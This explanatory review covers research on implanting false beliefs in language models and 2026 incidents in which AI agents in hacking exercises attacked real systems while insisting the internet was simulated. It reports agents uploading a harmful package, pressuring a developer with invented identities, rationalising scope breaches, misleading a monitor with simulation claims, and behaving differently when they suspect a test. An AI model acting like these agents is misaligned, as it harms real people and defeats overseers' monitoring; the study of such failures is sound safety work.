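Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, and let it produce up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering. It changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer, it wrote that 350 °F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450 °F, which is a mild form of explaining away. The researchers suggest that developers have not trained models to question their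 own firm beliefs, so the result may not hold for later models.

The internal tests used probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones by the activity inside the model as it processes them. Ordinary probes classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The stricter probes in the table searched for any pattern that separated implanted falsehoods from true claims, including true claims implanted in the same way. Finding such a pattern does not prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that.

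Two other methods worked less well. A prompt asserting the claim could make a model act on it, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Editing the weights directly, with a technique meant to replace one stored fact with another, mostly failed to produce a belief that the model used.

A further experiment shows how little the apparent quality of the evidence can matter in training. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the absurd beliefs but had little or no effect on the others. When they asked the model whether it could trust the documents, it easily recognised from the notice that they were false. A person who understood such a notice would learn nothing about cakes from the documents. The model differs probably because training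 adjusts it to predict its documents, whether or not they are true. Only one version fully prevented the belief, and it consisted of conversations in which the model was told to pretend that the claim was true.

### Beliefs that spread, and beliefs that contradict each other

The implanted beliefs spread to some of their consequences. For example, the model with the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The false beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the invented documents were in English.

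A belief spread further when the documents were more varied. In one comparison, Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of the original description. The model still gave the false answer when they asked about the claim directly, but it used the claim much less in indirect tasks. Direct questions alone would not have shown this difference.

Other beliefs coexisted with their opposites. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that contained it. These answers contradict each other, so the model was not coherent, even though each answer might look fine by itself. Databases under brave semantics can give conflicting answers in the same way. Anyone who relies on such a model needs to know which belief will govern its next action, as do doctors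 treating patients with double bookkeeping. The gravity model's physics answers would not have revealed that it could also reject the law.

Some of the coherence in these experiments also came from the researchers. The invented descriptions were partly meant to settle in advance questions such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length under an inverse cube law of gravity, so a model that gives a coherent account of the false world may be repeating one it has read.

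### False statements in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues had to train a new model for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any statement placed between two markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents supporting many false statements, putting the relevant statement before each document. They then tested it on statements it had never seen.

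An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the statement and never mentioned the prompt as its source. By that measure, the original model, Qwen3-8B, showed belief 9% of the time on simple questions. When it acted on a false statement, it nearly always added that the statement came from the prompt. Training on 100 statements raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

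The original model correctly distinguished between the prompt giving New York as the capital of Canada and New York actually being the capital. The training removed that distinction. One trained model went on to invent authorities to support a false statement, and explained away the true account by calling it outdated.

The prompted belief was often nearly as strong as one trained in separately on questions about consequences and on rough estimates. But when a user replied that reliable sources contradicted the answer, models that had learned a single claim from thousands of documents were more likely to keep their answer than models with the prompted belief.

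Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the statement without mentioning the prompt. This raised some of its scores, but they acknowledge that the model may have learned only to stop naming its source. They therefore examined its internal activity with the Jacobian lens, which translates that activity into the words it points towards. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often when the prompt contained a false statement, but this difference almost disappeared after training. This is some evidence that the trained model was not internally treating the statement as false, although it could have represented doubt in a form that a list of words would not capture.

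They also asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and made-up names such as the Ondari River. Models trained on one false claim lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the model given its claims in the prompt kept most of it. A false belief can thus weaken a model's judgement on unrelated matters, and a test covering only the claim would not detect this.

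### Agents that search for the answer

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it take several steps and use tools such as web search, so it can look for more evidence when something contradicts what it learned in training. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this and whether they tell the user about conflicts they have not resolved. The study covered four agent programs, including Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenHands with GPT-5.

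For their most realistic tests, they chose difficult research questions on which a model, without tools, had given a wrong answer and then stood by it when asked to check. They gave each agent three scores:

- Identify measures how well it recognised conflicts before its final answer, without seeing conflicts where there were none.
- Solve is how often, after noticing a conflict, it made a new tool call and then finished properly.
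- Escalate is how often it admitted some uncertainty in its final answer, counting only questions with a conflict that it got wrong.

Agents were more accurate in some tests, and less accurate in others, on questions where their model began with a confident wrong belief. On one set of web-search questions, an agent using Qwen3.5-9B was right 14% of the time when its model began with such a belief and 3% of the time otherwise. On another set, MoNaCo, the GPT-5 agent scored 30% with such a belief and 50% without. But each comparison was between different questions, so either result may reflect a difference in difficulty.

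Sun and colleagues avoided that problem with a simpler test, which paired the same question with two passages that agreed or two that contradicted each other. The GPT-5 agent's accuracy fell from 58% when the passages agreed to 3% when they conflicted. Confusion alone probably doesn't explain so steep a fall, because an agent that picked a passage at random should score much higher than 3% if one of the two is right. The choice of questions or the scoring may explain part of the drop.

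Agents often noticed a conflict but failed to report it. Claude Code scored 90 out of 100 for recognising conflicts on the web-search questions, yet its wrong answers often contained no sign of doubt. Across all the agents and question sets, the estimated Escalate rate fell from about 38% where accuracy was lowest to under 10% where it was highest. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, agents mentioned the right answer most often in the first tenth of the run. In runs with those early mentions, the right answer appeared before the agent settled on a wrong one, though the agent may not have seriously considered it.

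One possible cause is that developers and testers usually reward correct answers and give no credit for admitting doubt. Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, this raised the Escalate rate from 2% to 61% for the GPT-5 agent and from 14% to 61% for Claude Code, but the GPT-5 agent's accuracy fell from 30% to 23%.

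That trade could be worthwhile, because an admission of doubt gives a user a chance to check, as the rejected sensor readings did for the A321's technicians. But Escalate counts only wrong answers, so an agent that added a warning to every answer would score 100%. To know whether the instruction helps, users would also need to know how often it makes agents cast doubt on correct answers.

### When a familiar rule stops working

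Language models can also keep following familiar rules after researchers change them, as they did in an experiment with the puzzle game *Baba Is You* cited by Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. But nobody knows exactly how firmly an ordinary language model holds a rule, or how many failures should make it stop following one. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore built a simpler game and trained small models from scratch on 9 million recorded rounds.

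In the game, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer always does. Every failure looks the same. If the lock has changed in 5% of cases, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a changed lock after *k* failures as

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

Let *b* be the probability that the lock has changed. With one attempt left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − *b*) and the hammer with probability *b*, so the hammer is the better choice when *b* is above 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44. The table compares this with what the models did.

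| Failures of the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Model's probability of choosing the hammer | The same after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Before reward training, the models matched the correct probabilities almost exactly. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how often a rule appeared in the recorded games, the models surprisingly responded more to each failure of a rule seen in 90,000 games than to each failure of one seen in 900. This is probably because the models also learned from the extra games how often that rule changes and what a failure means. Seeing a rule more often need not make a belief in it harder to revise, at least if the examples include exceptions.

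Reward training, or reinforcement learning, has a model make many attempts and strengthens the choices that win. After this training, the models stayed with the key more often after one failure, when that was still the better choice, and switched more often after two. Because the key usually wins, the training could instead have led them to keep choosing it after repeated failures.

The exception arose when the recorded games hardly ever showed a player switching in time. When players switched after two failures in at most one of 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to do it. Training reduced the already small chance that the model would try the hammer by a quarter to a half. Reward training can strengthen only what the model tries, and a model that almost never tries the hammer is almost never rewarded for using it. With four to eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs did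 learn to switch at the one-in-232 level.

This resembles Cromwell's rule, because a choice with a tiny probability can still become the preferred one given enough experience, but a choice with probability 0 is never tried. The main models had only about 11 million weights and a vocabulary of 108 words, so whether large language models behave the same way is still untested.

### From test questions to systems in use

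In most of these experiments, researchers created the conflict or chose questions likely to contain one, so the results cannot show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use or how often the model is wrong when they do. Both matter for judging a model. A model that keeps its own answer in only 13% of conflicts would suit a company whose documents are nearly always accurate, but would be dangerous for a service whose users paste in rumours.

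The test passages also come with little information that a model could use to judge them. In ordinary use, a document may have an author, a date and other documents to compare it with, and an agent may be able to check these. Many of the models were also small or outdated by late 2026, though the agent tests included some stronger ones. Since larger models tended to resist users' claims more, the rates for small models may overstate how easily a leading model would be swayed.

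Another limitation of implanted beliefs is that they may respond differently from a model's ordinary mistakes to the same evidence. Implanted beliefs get their strength from thousands of documents that all support one claim, whereas a model picks up its ordinary mistakes from sources that may disagree.

None of these experiments kept adding evidence long enough to show that a belief is unrevisable. The debates with the implanted models, for example, lasted only four turns. Developers can also retrain a model, so a belief that no conversation will change may still disappear in the next version. Outside experiments, some models have denied the current date or recent news, and in 2026 some AI agents dismissed evidence about their own situation.

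## AI agents that dismissed evidence about their own situation

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's new model Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it rejected the claim. When he showed it news articles as proof, it called them fabricated. Karpathy then noticed that web search was off. Once he turned it on, the model found the date and accepted it. Two months later, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and some chatbots told users that this had not happened. Others searched the web before answering and confirmed it.

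A model has some reason to distrust an article that a user pastes into a conversation, because the user could have forged it. A search result is harder to fake. But people always use a model after its training data end, often by a year or more, so it should expect the current date to be later than anything in that data.

A chatbot that is wrong about the date gives wrong answers, but an agent that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can harm real people while describing them as part of an exercise. This happened several times in 2026. Researchers later replayed some of the agents' runs with altered evidence to find out what the agents believed and whether those beliefs affected their actions.

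### Agents told that they had no internet access

Developers test how well a new AI model can break into computers, since criminals might use it for that. In a common test, called capture the flag, an agent attacks an invented company's network to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during such exercises. The agent was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

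Each agent therefore started with the false belief that everything it could reach was part of an exercise, and it had good reason to trust the source of that belief. It then came across things that did not fit, such as live websites run by real companies. These contradicted the belief only if the agent also assumed that nobody building an exercise would include them. An agent could keep the belief by deciding that the exercise was more elaborate than it had thought.

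That explanation is possible but much less probable than it may seem. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a configuration error has put it on the real internet, a 0.1% chance that it is in a replica of the whole internet, and a 98.9% chance that it is in an ordinary simulation with a few invented machines. It then finds a great many working public websites. An ordinary simulation would not contain them, so only the first two possibilities remain, and the real internet is ten times as likely as the replica. The agent's earlier confidence was in an ordinary simulation, and it does not carry over to a replica just because both are called simulations.

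### How Mythos 5 read the signs

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to selected organisations. It reached the real internet at action 30 of about 1,880, and later uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. After finding many real websites, it wrote in its reasoning that they were part of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

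The agent came closest to changing its mind at action 81, when it noticed that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet. It wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and unacceptable. But in the same passage it concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated, and carried on.

To find out whether the model could recognise the evidence at all, Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly done so in three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. (Three is 1% of roughly 300, not of 1,880, so these percentages probably cover only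 some of the actions.)

The comparison is a little unfair to the original run. The copies were asked a direct question and had not read instructions stating that there was no internet access. A model that had read those instructions should start out more doubtful. But the original run should also have ended up more convinced than any of the copies, because it received all the evidence and each copy saw only one item.

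The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging a possible real effect |
|---|---|
| Soon after it settled on the upload, at about action 70 | about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | about 60% |
| About action 250 | about 15% |
| After action 870, including when it published the package | almost none |
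| After action 1,690 | about 40%, then about 30% |

Signs of the real internet kept accumulating, so a belief based on the evidence would have moved the other way. The last two changes came right after compactions, in which software replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. The second summary may have left out some of the model's own arguments for a simulation, which would explain why the model became more willing to acknowledge harm. But the first summary had the opposite effect.

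The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time under ordinary questioning, and 27% of the time when the researchers described its reply as a private note that the operators would not see. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect, but whether a website is real does not depend on who reads the answer.

When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when challenged, without any new evidence. If harming a real company is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise, an agent should stop whenever the chance is above about 1%, just as the greenhouse controller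 should heat whenever the chance of frost is above 1%. Neither of the model's estimates was clearly below that threshold.

### Changing the statement without changing the action

To test whether the controller leaves the heating off because it believes the air is warm, the greenhouse's owner could persuade it that the air may be cold, then watch the heating. If the heating stays off, the belief that the air was warm may not have been the reason.

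Anthropic ran a similar test on Mythos 5 by resampling, which means returning to one point in the recorded run, editing what the model had just seen, and letting it continue. At action 67, just before the model committed to the upload, the researchers added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate details. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the added signs. In one of these replays, it wrote that the site looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

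The researchers then tried a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. After reading it, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

The belief was therefore revisable, and it had some influence on what the model did. Perhaps the model would stop only if it was certain that the target was real, and "might be real" was not enough. That policy would be reckless but consistent. Or the model may have settled on its plan first and then written whatever allowed it to continue. The explicit line is not enough to tell which explanation is right, since it gave the model almost nothing to argue with. The model may also have obeyed the line because it read it as a warning to stay away.

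Another experiment weakly supports the second explanation. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one further turn of its own work, and 40% of the time after three, even though the reminder was still true. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also influenced how the model interpreted new evidence.

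The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that translates it into short English descriptions. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

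### A replica of the whole internet

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. An unreleased research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable, tested this at length and still got the answer wrong. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it the model reached the public internet. It wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether this internet was real. One certificate exactly matched the published fingerprint of the real issuer. But a well-known public file store was missing, and one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model thought was too fast for a real connection. It decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet.

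The date of June 2026 counted against this, so the model suggested that the copy might be set in the future. In another run, during a later test of biased reasoning, the model similarly assumed that the real year was 2025 and concluded that certificates dated 2026 had to be part of a simulation. An agent that makes Gemini 3's mistake about the date can therefore treat evidence that it is in the real world as evidence that it is not.

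During this stretch, the research model interpreted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. Separate copies that saw the same items one at a time interpreted 66% as signs of a real system. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because the figures cover only a period when the model was considering whether the system was real. When the researchers replayed that period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original error was not just bad luck.

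The research model admitted fault much more readily than Mythos 5. When asked, it always acknowledged at least some bias, and in 28% of answers it concluded instead that the environment was real. In one answer, it said it had demanded very strong proof that the environment was real while accepting signs of a simulation at face value. People apply a similar double standard to studies that contradict their opinions.

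When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, the agent said no in 225 of 300 replies. In 210 of those 225, it continued its task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. A promise to stop if the target is real does little to restrain an agent if it can always avoid concluding that the target is real.

In the original run, the model eventually recognised the name of a real company and left it alone. However, when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 200 actions about two-thirds of the time. But if its decisions are closely linked, a run that does not stop early may never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the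 truth.

What this model wrote about its situation affected its actions. It backed off every time the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the environment was simulated. Evidence in its surroundings had a much weaker effect, because the model could interpret it for itself.

The researchers also changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if something in its environment had failed. It then gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that the model came to believe in the replica partly because it had no acceptable way to stop. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, it stayed away from real targets but always went looking for a simulated one.

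### A real target and an assumed permission

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the invented company it was supposed to attack, then found a real company with almost the same name. Its reasoning described this new target as a real website with real users. When researchers asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, and when they asked whether it had permission to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. The explanation it favoured most was that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

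The assumption it protected was therefore about permission. The researchers tested this by adding different kinds of text to the run.

| Text added | Took any action against the real site | Did more than read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

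Evidence about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour a lot, while more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect of a model that already accepted it. Its stated belief therefore matched its behaviour much better than Mythos 5's did. Its main failing was that it hardly ever checked the belief. When the researchers replayed key moments, it considered ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of cases, but when they asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

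A test of only whether Opus 4.7 recognised real systems would have found nothing wrong. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident was similar. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but it nearly always referred to the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. It had also tried to abandon the task when its target became unreachable, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

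### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this mainly on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet simulated. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to "motivated reasoning" as well as poor security. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

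The first explanation treated a stated belief as the cause of an action. In the Mythos 5 replays, however, researchers could change the statement a great deal without changing the action. A belief that an agent states in every paragraph may therefore be a justification that it produces because it is already continuing. From the outside, such a justification looks just like a core belief. But refuting a core belief, if that were possible, would change the agent's actions, whereas an agent that needs a justification can find another one.

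This affects how developers might fix the problem. They might only need to give better information, such as accurate instructions about what it can reach, to a model that was sincerely mistaken about its surroundings, but a model that looks for reasons to continue would need training to stop, or an external system that blocks the action whatever the model believes. Mythos 5 probably had some of both problems, since it dropped its original plan after the plainest statement of the facts.

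Training may also have given the models good reason to suspect a simulation. Many of the websites and applications they practised on were imitations, so "this is simulated" was usually correct in training, and a model with that history could come to expect simulations elsewhere. But Anthropic points out that the models also concluded that harmful actions are acceptable in a simulation. An agent that cannot reliably tell whether its surroundings are real cannot safely act on that conclusion.

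### The British incident and two reports

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in its own tests in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately left internet access on. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure a software developer to accept harmful code, but the developer refused.

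iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning about GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent thought it "more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". It was right about both the date and the website, but it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. The agent had given up the belief that the internet was simulated and kept a smaller one, that these people were, which was enough to let it continue. The same retreat appeared when Anthropic later imitated the incidents in simulations. In 24% of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that those it was dealing with were bots or actors.

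In August, AISI could not yet tell to what extent the agent had believed it was in a test. It published a fuller investigation on 23 October, the same day as a separate one by Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results from simulated copies of the original exercise. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

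According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. One weakness is that the question itself may have made the model think about harm, in which case the copies that were not asked might never have considered it.

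AISI also found that the model's invalid arguments all concluded that its targets were simulated. If carelessness alone had caused these errors, one would expect at least a few in the other direction. Some imbalance is natural because the exercise itself made a simulation seem likely, but the absence of any opposite errors is hard to explain without a bias.

(In AISI's copies of the exercise, the targets actually were simulated, so the model's conclusion was true even though its arguments for it were bad. The researchers therefore judged the arguments and not the conclusion. They recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.)

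AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an explicit statement stopped Mythos 5's original plan. But Anthropic's statement appeared in the latest output and described a machine, while AISI's appeared in a summary of past work and described a person. The difference in placement may explain part of the difference in results, since a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns.

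Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the company also replayed one run from a single point. Mythos 5 began the attack on GitHub in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

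### Whether newer models have improved

In Anthropic's simulated exercises in September, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do harm when they reached that conclusion. But in a replay of the research model's run, Opus 5 almost never backed off at the point where that model began to attack neighbouring systems.

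XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may not behave as well in ordinary use.

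Some direct evidence suggests that training affects biased reasoning. Anthropic left certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training, including some impossible ones that rewarded the model for accepting failure, and now considers this a mistake. When it trained another version from the same midpoint with more such tasks, that version's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. But both scores came from simulated tests, so they cannot rule out that the second version was also better at noticing tests.

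Awareness of a test can also make a model more reckless if it thinks nothing around it is real, as happened with Mythos 5, or more careful if it thinks somebody is checking its behavior. Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably reveal which thought, if either, was guiding it.

A model whose reasoning is more biased does not always act more harmfully. Claude Opus 4.7 had a slightly worse average score for biased reasoning than Mythos 5, but it took a severely harmful action less often, in 22% of the simulated exercises. The bias scores and harm rates come from different sets of scenarios, so the comparison is rough.

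### Models that judge other models

These findings rest on few cases. The four Anthropic incidents involved seven runs, four of which were of the same exercise. The AISI cases came from 10 runs of one exercise. All took place in hacking tests with the usual safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often this behavior occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases of similar severity and found none, but it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out.

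Anthropic, which made the models, also produced most of the detailed evidence. There is some reason to trust its account, because it published findings that reflect badly on it, including the withdrawal of an earlier claim. AISI's investigation is a partial check, since AISI (2026) states that Anthropic did its analysis independently.

Most of the percentages come from language models that classified what other models wrote. Anthropic's researchers read flagged outputs but could not check everything. They trust comparisons, such as 11% against 88%, more than any single figure, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will probably err the same way for both figures.

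An Anthropic test gives a reason for caution about such graders. It checked whether a language model acting as a monitor would have noticed the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the agent's repeated claims about a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning would not always help, because the monitor caught the research model only through that model's written remarks about the harm it had done.

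Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information. AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR review the British incident.
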